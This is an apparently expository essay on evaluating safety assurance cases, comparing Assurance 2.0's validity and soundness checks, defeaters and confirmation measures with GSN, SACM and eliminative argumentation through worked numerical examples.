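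The flow chart seems the better guide for developers. Gaps are normal while a case is under construction, but a circular argument, or a block whose claim differs from the one needed above it, is a mistake at any stage. If a tool reports both as "invalid", developers may get used to ignoring the word. The distinction matters less in the final evaluation, since either fault is enough to keep the case from being accepted.

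### Strength of evidence as a truth value

The value of the measured claim depends only on whether the evidence is present. One block higher, the useful claim is true, unsupported or false depending on how strong the evidence is. That value passes up the tree and helps determine whether the whole argument is valid, so the strength of the evidence affects validity. This is hard to reconcile with the statement, also in the defeaters report, that validity does not depend on what the claims mean.

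People grade the evidence, using the ideas behind confirmation measures, and the program takes that grade as an input, along with the flag that shows whether the evidence is present. The program then calculates validity mechanically, but the result depends on human judgement. If an assessor changes the grade from "strongly favourable" to "neutral", the argument stops being valid even though its boxes and arrows are unchanged. Validity is then no longer purely a matter of the argument's form.

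The boundaries between the grades are also unclear. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not say what threshold to use. They suggest finding one through numerical experiments, and advise against using numerical scores as a rigid criterion. That flexibility suits an assessor forming an overall judgement, but assigning one of three values requires a cut-off. Moderately favourable evidence, which is neither "strongly positive" nor "neutral", would presumably count as unsupported and so have the same effect on the argument as no evidence.

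### How defeaters bring soundness into the validity check

Clarissa/ASCE assumes that every step is sound until someone attaches a defeater, rather than providing a tick box to mark steps as sound. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer defeaters because each can include an explanation of what is wrong and have its own subcase. Defeaters also let the validity check account for doubts about soundness. If a reviewer attaches "I do not believe this narrative justification" to a block, the block's parent claim becomes unsupported, and the validity check propagates this to the claims above it, making the argument invalid.

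Even a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" overrides all the support that the claim already has, whether or not the doubt is correct. A defeater that someone has investigated and confirmed has the same effect on the claim, so users have to check the defeater's own value to know what to do next. Someone still has to investigate an unsupported defeater, while a true one means that the argument, and perhaps the system, needs to change. The tool does not compare the wording of the defeater with that of the claim, so people must also judge whether the doubt is relevant.

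Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a light. The argument is that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. A defeater challenges the side-claim on the grounds that any of the three could work now but fail soon. The team has good evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED, so "the bulb is OK now but wears out" becomes false. Nobody has examined whether the switch or the wiring will fail soon, so those two possibilities are unsupported. The defeater is therefore unsupported too, and so are the side-claim it challenges and the top claim that the light is OK. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the main argument should be extended to cover future failures.

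Defeaters can also challenge evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* discusses a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, which claims that incident monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". A defeater challenges the evidence for this claim. The safety case's developers can refute the defeater, reduce the problem, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. The paper supposes that a minor doubt remains about how quickly monitoring detects attacks, but not about whether it detects them. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the developers would then ignore the residual doubt and weigh the rest of the evidence. The check would mark "within 1 day" as true even though the developers had accepted a doubt about that time limit. They would do better to relax the limit in the claim.

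Defeaters also narrow the gap between "logically valid" and the stronger "fully valid", which adds the requirements that the steps are deductive and that only residual defeaters remain. Once the validity calculation includes defeaters, an unresolved one already prevents the argument from being logically valid, so the only remaining difference is deductiveness. Users can also flag a step that isn't deductive by attaching a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some inductive steps, asking for steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Developers can satisfy the check by covering an inductive step with an assumption or accepting it as a residual risk.

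The tool's report that an argument is valid means that the argument's structure is complete and no recorded objection is outstanding. An argument that nobody has read can therefore get the same result as one that a hostile reviewer has studied for a month. This does not establish whether the result misleads reviewers in practice.

### What the software could do

The May 2024 report on defeaters describes refutational reasoning, the part of the method that can make claims false, but Clarissa/ASCE did not yet support it, according to a note in the report. Users presumably had to enter counter-evidence as a defeater, which would make the claim unsupported rather than false.

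By August 2024, Murugesan and colleagues could do some of this reasoning outside the main validity check. Their addition to ASCE exports the argument to s(CASP), with the top claim as both a positive and a negative query. If s(CASP) can prove the top claim, it outputs an explanation of the proof. If it can't, the negative query returns the unresolved defeaters that prevent the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby then say in their September 2024 paper that the validity plugin can evaluate arguments with defeaters using all three values. Either the team had added the feature since May, or the paper describes the design rather than the working software. Later sources do not settle which is true. Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* announces new features for Assurance 2.0 in the company's tool. The project page lists tools for logical and probabilistic assessment,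 defeaters and residual doubts, but does not mention refutational reasoning or counter-evidence.

The missing value may matter less for a finished case. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers should resolve all defeaters, counterarguments and counter-evidence before they assess soundness, so that only positive arguments remain, although the report's introduction puts logical assessment first. During development, though, "unsupported" and "false" require different work. If the claim "there is no unreachable code" is unsupported, the team may only need more tests or a better report, but if it is false, they have to change the software.

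## How is the merit of evidence judged once it is present?

A coverage report can be accurate and well documented and still give little reason to believe that a program has no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask assessors to judge how strongly evidence supports the useful claim, which is in the upper of the two blocks. An assessor might first think to estimate P(C|E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E.

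P(C|E) can be high even when the evidence adds no support, because the claim may have been just as probable before anyone ran a test. If careful engineers wrote the program, an assessor might start out 90 per cent sure that it has no unreachable code, and would still be 90 per cent sure after a worthless test campaign. The case would appear to rest on the tests but would actually rest on the engineers' reputation.

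In a small model with invented figures from Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report, a system's high probability of being correct comes mostly from the starting assumptions, not the tests. A correct system passes its tests 98.53 per cent of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33.07 per cent of the time. A system that passes is 99.49 per cent likely to be correct, but the starting assumptions already made it about 98.5 per cent likely. Incorrect systems pass this often partly because the test oracle is unreliable. When Bloomfield and Rushby require a testable specification before testing begins, which makes a correct oracle more likely, an incorrect system passes only 13.33 per cent of the time. Although the tests are now much better at catching incorrect systems, the probability that a passing system is correct rises only to 99.85 per cent.

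### Keynes's measure and Good's measure

Confirmation measures compare two probabilities instead of reporting one. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed this one in 1921:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

P(C) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence. To use the measure, an assessor has to ask how much more probable the claim has become because of the evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, gave his name to another:

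Good(C, E) = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

To use the Good measure, the assessor has to judge how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. Zero means that the evidence makes no difference, and a negative value means that it counts against the claim. In base 10, a value of 1 means that the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

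Take the assessor who starts with P(C) = 0.9. Suppose the tests call each function directly, so that coverage would probably be full even if the program contained unreachable code. The assessor puts the probability of full coverage at 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(C|E) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80) = 0.855 / 0.935 ≈ 0.914

Now suppose engineers derive the tests from the requirements and measure coverage on the executable code. Full coverage would be surprising if the claim were false, so the assessor lowers its probability in that case from 0.80 to 0.05.

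| Evidence | P(E\|C) | P(E\|not C) | P(C\|E) | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.914 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.043 | 1.28 |

The weak evidence reduces the doubt about the claim from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent, and the strong evidence to 0.6 per cent. Good's measure clearly separates the two. Keynes's measure is small in both cases, because a claim that starts with a probability of 0.9 can't become much more probable. Even perfect evidence would raise the probability only to 1, giving a Keynes measure of 0.046, and the strong evidence comes close to that.

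Good's question can also show that a measured claim is badly worded. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of "passed N tests" as support for a claim about reliability. An unreliable system could meet this claim too, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. They therefore change the claim to say that the system handled N successive demands without failure and had no other failures.

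### How much weight is enough?

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to accept evidence only when its weight crosses a threshold. The choice of measure matters more than they acknowledge. With a threshold of 0.1 on Keynes' measure, no evidence could be accepted for a claim whose prior probability was above about 0.79. Developers of critical systems usually have good grounds for a high prior before they test, so a fixed threshold on this measure would be hardest to meet for well-designed systems.

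In their September 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby attach numbers to a verbal scale, with 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.9 for "confident". When evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident, the Keynes measure is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", although the measure can't exceed 0.30 from a neutral start. The Good measure for the same change is 0.95, which means that the evidence is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

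The two measures rank that expert's evidence and the strong coverage evidence above differently. Keynes's measure gives the expert's evidence the higher score, 0.26 to 0.043, and Good's gives the coverage evidence the higher score, 1.28 to 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that measures can rank cases differently, but expect them to agree when evidence is strong. The measures do not agree here, where both items are fairly strong and the priors differ. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a measure from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, 1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C), which always reaches 1 when the evidence makes the claim certain. It gives 0.15 for the weak coverage evidence, 0.94 for the strong and 0.85 for the expert's, so it would suit a fixed threshold better than Keynes's.

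Weight alone is not enough either. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease, but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people, and 1 per cent of the population has the disease. A positive result has a Good measure of 1 and a Keynes measure almost as high, yet the patient has only about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. An assessor who relied on a threshold for weight could therefore accept a claim that is probably false. The requirement for indefeasible justification should prevent this, but only if the assessor looks at P(C|E) as well as the measure.

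Bloomfield and Rushby like Keynes's measure for a different reason. Bayes' theorem makes it equal to log [ P(E|C) / P(E) ], so an assessor can estimate the same quantity in two ways. If the two estimates differ, at least one of the judgements needs to be reconsidered. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting with this check and then using Good's measure to consider counterclaims.

A team can use the same algebra to choose what evidence to collect next. If the team already has evidence E1, a further item E2 multiplies the probability of the claim C by P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1). After a thousand successful tests, another success of the same kind is likely anyway, so the ratio is close to 1. Static analysis can find faults that the tests would miss, so a clean result from it would be less predictable and would raise the probability of the claim more.

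### Why Bloomfield and Rushby allow informal use

Few assessors have reliable figures for P(E|not C). Bloomfield and Rushby prefer numerical or verbal estimates, but require only that the narrative justification consider how far the evidence raises belief in the claim or distinguishes it from alternatives. An assessor can therefore ask Good's question, "would we have seen this anyway?", without assigning a number. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* did this, using five verbal categories from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

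Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that weighing evidence comes naturally to people. Sceptics might object by citing a well-known experiment in which psychologists describe Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the feminist bank teller, although a combination can never be more probable than one of its parts. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a newer interpretation, on which people are judging which description the evidence supports better rather than which is more probable.

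If this defence is right and people answer a question about probability with a judgement of weight, assessors may do the same even when Assurance 2.0 later asks them for an actual probability. The example also shows how a claim can gain support from evidence about only half of it, since nothing in the description suggests that Linda works in a bank. To prevent this, Bloomfield and Rushby require support for every part of a compound claim. For instance, evidence about timing alone should not establish that software meets both its timing and its memory limits.

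Good himself supplied a warning about intuition. Consider the claim that all ravens are black. Seeing a black raven seems bound to support it, at least slightly. But suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds:

| | Black ravens | White ravens | Other birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| World 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in World 2, where the claim is false. The Good measure is therefore about −1. If we began by thinking the two worlds equally likely, the probability that all ravens are black drops from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

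In Good's example, a black raven counts against the claim that all ravens are black only because of what we know about the alternative. Assessors face the same problem when a review finds and fixes 200 faults. That record might support the claim that few faults remain if the alternative is a careless review of similar software, but it could count against the claim if the alternative is a design so poor that any review would find hundreds. An assessor who only asks whether the evidence fits the claim won't notice the difference. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for further evidence to rule out such alternatives. In Good's example, a larger sample of birds would soon show how common ravens are, and so which world they came from.

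### Lower thresholds for less critical systems

A fault in a cabin entertainment system matters less than one in flight controls, and standards allow for this. DO-178C has levels from A, the most demanding, to E, and the standards for industrial control systems and cars have similar scales. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on a sound argument at every level, but let developers lower some thresholds for evidence and rigour.

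For example, a team might measure branch coverage instead of MC/DC. Branch coverage requires the tests to take each branch of a decision, but not to show that every condition affects the outcome. In the earlier example of reverse thrust, two tests would be enough instead of four, and neither would need the maintenance switch to be on. These tests would be cheaper, but they could miss a fault in how the program handles the switch.

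Developers can also weaken claims or change the kind of evidence. If they replace static analysis with human inspection, they no longer have to argue that the analysis tool is sound, but they have to argue that the reviewers are effective. They should not delete an inconvenient subclaim, because the remaining subclaims would no longer guarantee the parent claim. DO-178C allows a different shortcut at level D. At levels A to C, developers check the code against detailed low-level requirements, and check those requirements against the high-level ones. At level D, they compare the code directly with the high-level requirements, which is a larger and less convincing step.

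After any of these changes an assessor may still judge the argument sound, although there is less reason to believe its top claim. The word "sound" therefore means little to a reader who does not know which thresholds the assessors used. Bloomfield and Rushby use numerical confidence partly to express such differences in support for the claim.

### Why numerical confidence comes after soundness

In a deductive argument, one false premise makes a step unsound. In many calculations of confidence, however, strong support for some claims can make up for weak support for others. Bloomfield and Rushby think that people who calculate confidence first use one number to judge both whether the argument is sound and how strongly to believe it. They want assessors to judge soundness first, then use numbers to find weaknesses, compare arguments and decide where more evidence would be worth its cost. If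 the numbers reveal a problem, assessors can reconsider the argument's soundness.

Their earlier calculations show why they are reluctant to decide by a number. In one, they multiplied confidence in all the claims beneath a step. If every step has three subclaims and a side-claim, and confidence in each claim at the bottom is 0.99, confidence falls to 0.96 one level up, then to 0.85, 0.52 and 0.07. Removing a whole branch of evidence would raise the calculated confidence. By December 2025 they had stopped recommending this method for general use, in favour of formulas that depend on how the subclaims are related. For example, if two diverse kinds of evidence support the same claim, assessors multiply the doubts, so 95 per cent and 90 per cent confidence combine to give 99.5 per cent.

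At the bottom of the argument, the December 2025 formula is

conf(useful claim) = P(useful claim | measured claim) × conf(side-claim)

Assessors or subject experts estimate how probable the useful claim is given the evidence, and confidence in the side-claim comes from the subcase beneath it. For example, if full coverage makes the absence of unreachable code 95 per cent probable, and confidence in the side-claim is 90 per cent, then confidence in the useful claim is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5 per cent. In the coverage argument, confidence in the side-claim is often either full or zero. If the team measured source code instead of executable code, confidence in both the side-claim and the useful claim is zero.

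The formula has no term for doubt about the measured claim because the default mentioned earlier sets P(measured claim | evidence) to 1. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that the claim attached to the evidence should be "an agreed fact", with any inference spelled out elsewhere. The default would be safer under this condition, but the earlier coverage examples showed that not every measured claim meets it.

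Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation of their general formula casts doubt on the default. They say that confidence in a measured claim about coverage depends on the test procedures and how the team performed them, not only on what the report says. In their example, the subclaim has a confidence of 0.8, the inference from coverage to reachability 0.95 and the side-claim 0.9, which gives a result of 68.4 per cent. Setting the subclaim to 1 would raise the result to 85.5 per cent, so the default could hide a substantial doubt. Confirmation measures would not reveal that doubt either, because the December 2025 report uses the measured claim as E and so takes it as given there too.

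Including a factor for doubt about the measured claim makes the result slightly pessimistic, because the useful claim might be true even if the measurement was wrong. This seems a better default for a safety argument. Even for a claim that merely repeats the record, a value of 1 is safe only if another part of the calculation accounts for whether the record is trustworthy. When a concern such as poor configuration management affects many parts of a case, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests a separate top-level claim that the evidence is trustworthy.

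### Can the numbers be trusted?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five use Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Six use theories of evidence that let assessors record uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the proposers' own examples where they could, then changed some of the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine of the 12 proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that did not suit the test. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate this result when they write that all 12 methods can give implausible answers.

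In one proposal, a Bayesian network calculates confidence that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The network includes confidence that the list of hazards is complete:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence in safety |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list has gaps should not be 86 per cent confident in the system. The network produces this figure because its probability table makes the premises at least 80 per cent likely to be adequate even when the list is incomplete. The proposers called that table "very arbitrary".

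Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 the completeness of the list is a side-claim. Assessors with such low confidence in that claim could not judge it true, so they would reject the argument as unsound before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method multiplies confidence in the hazards by confidence in the list. Starting from 90 per cent, they get 89.9 per cent for the optimistic case and 76.5 per cent for the original. They give 0.009 per cent for the pessimistic case because they misquote the input as 0.01 per cent; with the 0.1 per cent that Graydon and Holloway used, the result would be 0.09 per cent. With either figure, confidence in safety now collapses when confidence in the list does, so on this example their arithmetic is enough to answer the critique, even without the rule that soundness comes first.

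Their reply is weaker where many well-supported subclaims hide one poorly supported one. Graydon and Holloway took a method that judged evidence for 21 hazards and made the evidence for one very poor. The method's score for how well the evidence supported safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument remained acceptable. When they counted 19 of the well-supported hazards as one, without changing the system or the quality of the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. The argument no longer passed, solely because of an arbitrary choice about how to divide up the hazards.

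Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their new formulas are also not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. With 19 equally weighted hazards at 95 per cent confidence and one at 5 per cent, the average would be 90.5 per cent. They answer that this calculation would not take place, because assessors would never have judged the weak subclaim true. This answer leaves out the hard case, in which assessors wrongly accept the weak subclaim. If they gave it 60 per cent confidence, the average would be about 93 per cent, close to the 95 per cent it would be if all 20 subclaims were strong. A reader would have to inspect the individual figures, not just the average, to notice the 60.

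When confidence in subclaims is averaged, the result depends on how hazards are divided. Subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but replacing the stronger one with ten subclaims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and say that confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. This is true of a test campaign cut into ten parts, but hazards with separate evidence could each keep their 95 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby's own weighted formula is a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5 per cent if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced. Assessors then need a defensible way to assign weights by risk. Graydon and Holloway had complained that the proposals they studied explained weights only through examples, all of which weighted hazards equally.

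Part of Graydon and Holloway's concern was that organisations would use an unproven number to decide whether to put a system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce that danger by making the number secondary to the judgement of soundness. But the protection depends on how often people judge soundness correctly, which their recalculated examples do not test. Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, that acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and that higher confidence goes with fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report contains no such evidence for the new method.

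## How do other assurance methods divide the same work?

Every assurance method must address three questions about a piece of evidence: is it present, is it trustworthy, and does it support the claim? Assurance 2.0 treats only the first as a matter of validity. Other methods divide the questions differently.

Suppose a team runs 299 tests on a controller for train doors and sees no failures. It wants to claim that the controller has a reliability of at least 0.99, which 299 clean tests can support with 95 per cent confidence if they resemble real use. Three things might be wrong:

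- Nobody can find the test report.
- The team tested last month's build, not the one going into service.
- The tests were too easy. None of them had a bag caught in the door, although this happens every day.

### Rushby's earlier division

A few years before Assurance 2.0, Rushby was already trying to give assurance arguments a stricter meaning. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, complained that parts of the two main notations' meaning were undefined or left to the author's software tool. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, set out an alternative in which evidential steps support a claim with evidence and reasoning steps support a claim with other claims. No step may do both, so an author has to split a mixed step by adding a subclaim.

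Rushby assigned reasoning steps to logic and evidential steps to epistemology, the study of knowledge, because evidential steps concern what people know about the world. Assessors first weigh the evidence in each evidential step, and may use confirmation measures to do so. If the weight crosses a threshold, the claim becomes a premise for the reasoning steps above it, which are ordinary deduction.

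In Rushby's method, a case is valid if people judge its reasoning steps to be deductive and those steps survive challenge. It is sound if, in addition, every evidential step crosses the threshold and survives its own challenges. The strength of a sound case is the confidence it deserves, which Rushby limits to the confidence in its weakest evidential step.

In the door example, a single evidential step leads from the test report to the claim about reliability, so all three faults affect soundness. As in a logic textbook, the case could be valid without a test report.

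Trustworthiness and support go into the same weight. Rushby illustrates this with invented probabilities that a system passes its tests:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

If the oracle is certainly correct, a pass is 20 times as likely from a correct system as from an incorrect one. If there is an even chance that the oracle is bad, regardless of whether the system is correct, a correct system passes with a probability of 75 per cent and an incorrect one with a probability of 17.5 per cent, so the ratio falls to about 4.3. This is a sensible way to account for doubt about the oracle, but a reader who sees only the ratio can't tell whether the tests were undemanding or the oracle was in doubt.

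Assurance 2.0 split this scheme's evidential step into two blocks, so that the record of what happened has its own claim. It also made the judgement that steps are deductive part of soundness instead of validity. Checking validity required an expert in 2016, whereas software can do most of the later check.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing assurance arguments. Claims appear as rectangles called goals, and evidence as circles called solutions. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a solution only refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim, so its text must be a noun phrase such as "door controller test report".

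An author who draws an arrow between a goal and a solution asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish that the goal is true, and so answers yes to all three questions at once.

The core notation doesn't require a measured claim, so an author can connect "the controller has a reliability of at least 0.99" directly to the test report. But the standard's non-binding guidance warns against jumping to a solution too early. In its example, only "plant design" supports the goal that a defence-in-depth requirement "has been met".

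For authors who start from existing evidence, the guidance also recommends "evidence assertion" goals, which are about the evidence rather than the system. These sound like measured claims, and one example, "Hazard analysis has been conducted to company standard", fits that description. Another, "Hazardous failure rate of hazard <x> is 1E-5 per hour", is about the system. In Assurance 2.0 it would be a useful claim, and someone would have to justify the step from the analysis to the failure rate.

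Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2024 that GSN does not make the strong distinction between validity and soundness that Assurance 2.0 does. The version 3 standard only partly bears this out. Its guidance describes a staged review:

1. Reviewers identify the claims, evidence and structure.
2. They check that the argument is well formed, looking for circular reasoning, unconnected fragments and claims with nothing beneath them.
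3. They check that the author has explained enough for them to follow the argument.
4. They criticise the argument, asking for instance whether the support is relevant and covers the whole conclusion.
5. They audit the evidence, checking that it exists, supports the claims and comes from competent people and adequate tools.

Step 2 is close to a validity check. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests that software could do some of it, and that reviewers may as well stop if the argument fails this step. GSN reviewers who follow this advice judge an argument's form separately from its merit.

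But the GSN standard makes this separation only in its guidance and has no fixed term for it. It uses "valid" sometimes for assumptions that hold and sometimes for goals that nobody has defeated. It also has no rules for calculating whether a whole argument is valid. Bloomfield and colleagues are right that GSN does not draw the distinction strictly, but its guidance does draw it.

They also say that GSN lacks the value "unsupported". GSN has no such value in any formal calculation, but it does include the concept. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has left undeveloped. In one of the standard's worked examples, reviewers still believe a goal although its supporting argument has failed. The standard calls that goal "unsupported" and says that somebody must resolve the problem before the argument is final.

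Reviewers would discover the missing test report at different stages under the two methods. In GSN, the argument can pass step 2 as long as the diagram contains a circle naming the report, and reviewers don't discover until step 5 that there is no report. In Assurance 2.0, the missing report should make the argument invalid from the start.

Step 4 deals with the easy tests. A reviewer can record the objection in the diagram by drawing a challenge, GSN's equivalent of a defeater. Because the report is accurate, the challenge should point at the arrow, not the report. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is "all too easy" to attack good evidence when the fault is in how someone has used it.

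If the challenge succeeds, experts decide how much it weakens the rest of the argument. In one of the standard's examples, a goal has three lines of support, which might be arguments about the product, arguments about the process, and evidence from the field. When the third line fails, the reviewers keep the goal but regard its support as weaker. Under the usual Assurance 2.0 rule, the goal would become unsupported. The GSN approach seems closer to how engineers think about overlapping evidence, but two groups of experts could reach different results, and software could not determine which was right.

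### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed writing two arguments instead of one. They thought authors were including anything that might bear on safety, which made arguments long and rambling and hid the gaps. In their scheme, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls hazards. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

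A black square on an arrow, called an assurance claim point, connects the two arguments. The arrow can lead from a claim to another claim, to background information such as a list of hazards, or to evidence. For evidence, the confidence argument has one branch on whether the evidence is trustworthy and another on whether it is appropriate for the claim.

Each branch has to include positive reasons, the remaining doubts and an explanation of why these doubts are acceptable. A doubt may be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the safety argument would be little weaker if the doubt were correct. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with the design document for an insulin pump. A word processor might have corrupted the document, but there are no field reports of the program doing this, and tests on the finished pump would reveal a wrong design anyway.

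For the door controller, the safety argument would contain the reliability claim with the test report beneath it. The oracle's validation records would go under trustworthiness, and the choice of tests under appropriateness. The measured claim, "there were no failures in 299 tests", would not appear in the safety argument, because Hawkins and colleagues exclude claims about test reports and their contents. Their own example comes close to breaking this rule with the goal "Stress testing of component demonstrates that defined operating forces can be tolerated", which is partly about the testing.

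Sources differ on how to classify errors such as using the wrong build. A year earlier, Hawkins and Kelly's *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* had listed three questions: can this type of evidence support the claim, can this particular item support it, and can people trust the item to do what they expect of it? The paper puts reviewing the wrong version of the code under the second question, as a problem of relevance. The GSN guidance also treats the issue as one of relevance and gives test evidence from an earlier version as an example. In the insulin pump example, using the wrong version of the design document is a problem of trustworthiness, while Assurance 2.0 treats the issue as one of provenance.

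Both classifications are defensible. A report correctly labelled "build 41" is trustworthy but covers the wrong build, while a report labelled "build 42" is false if the team tested build 41. A method that assesses trust and support separately needs a rule for such cases, because otherwise two reviewers may each assume that the other has checked the build.

The current GSN standard adopts the black squares and lets authors put one on the solution as well as the arrow. A square on the solution leads to an argument that the report is trustworthy, and one on the arrow leads to an argument that the report supports the goal. With this extension, GSN separates the two questions at least as clearly as Assurance 2.0 does.

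Hawkins and Kelly also propose a way to find reasons to distrust evidence. The team lists what went into producing the evidence, such as people, tools, a written procedure and test cases, and applies guidewords to each item, as engineers do when they search for hazards. "Less" applied to people suggests that the testers may not be competent, while "as well as" suggests that the developers may have tested their own work. "Other than" applied to test cases suggests that someone may have defined the required output incorrectly, so that a faulty controller passes.

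Hawkins and colleagues accept that a large argument may have too many arrows to give each its own confidence argument, and they advise teams to start with the arrows that matter most for reducing risk. An arrow without a square could then mean either that the link is not a priority or that nobody has considered it.

### The OMG's metamodel

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), defines the parts of an assurance case and how they connect, so that different tools can exchange cases. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) describes SACM as unifying GSN with the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, from which the Assurance 2.0 blocks developed.

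OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3* uses separate links for reasoning and evidence. An AssertedInference link connects claims and means someone has declared that the truth of one implies the truth of the other. An AssertedEvidence link connects a claim to one or more artifacts, such as a test report. OMG says these artifacts "provide information that helps establish the truth" of the claim.

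SACM's "helps establish" is weaker than GSN's "sufficient to establish". The door team could truthfully link its 299 easy tests to the reliability claim in SACM, since they do help a little, but the same link in GSN would be an overstatement. A reader therefore learns less from the link alone in a SACM model.

SACM also treats links as elements, while the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification Version 2.2* (2021) reserves the word "element" for nodes. A SACM user can therefore describe the state of a link. SACM has one mark for an inference that the author assumes and another, "needsSupport", for an inference that requires more evidence or argument. This lets an author record that every subclaim is acceptable but that nobody has yet justified the step from them to the parent claim. "needsSupport" resembles "unsupported" in Assurance 2.0, except that a person declares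 "needsSupport", while the Assurance 2.0 rules calculate "unsupported".

SACM's main advantage for the door example is how it describes evidence. Its artifacts include results, activities and participants, and links show how they relate. If the team records which build each test run used, a program can compare those builds with the one going into service and find the mismatch. The program depends on correct records, and it would not detect that the tests were too easy.

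### Eliminative argumentation

In the method of John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, developers start by listing the reasons why a claim might be false. They then try to eliminate these reasons, and confidence in the claim grows as they succeed. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false.

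Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, distinguishes three kinds of defeater:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Door example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The doors fail whenever a bag is caught in them |
| Undermining | The evidence | The team tested last month's build |
| Undercutting | The inference | The tests missed important conditions |

His main example shows why the last two need separate answers. The claim is that a system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands, and the evidence is a static analysis that found no coding errors. Four doubts undermine the evidence: the tool may miss some errors, someone may have used it incorrectly, a human reviewer may have dismissed a real error, or the team may not have analysed all the code. Even if the developers eliminate all four, the system could still have timing errors or mistaken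 requirements, which static analysis does not detect. That doubt undercuts the inference, and better static analysis would not remove it.

Whether a doubt counts as undermining or undercutting depends on how the evidence claim is worded, as Goodenough's testing examples show. He classes doubt about whether tests were selected at random from real operating conditions as undermining, but the possibility that tests missed important conditions as undercutting. The lack of bags in the easy door tests could be either. It undercuts the inference from "299 tests passed", which is true, but undermines the claim "299 tests drawn at random from normal service passed", which is false. Writers of measured claims in Assurance 2.0 face the same choice of wording.

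The methods also use terms differently. Goodenough applies "validity" to claims, evidence and reasoning, so by "valid evidence" he means evidence whose assertion is right. An Assurance 2.0 assessor would discuss that under soundness. Goodenough also points out that "strong evidence" has two meanings. Video is stronger than eyewitness testimony because there are fewer reasons to doubt it, while a DNA match is strong because of what it implies about a person's identity.

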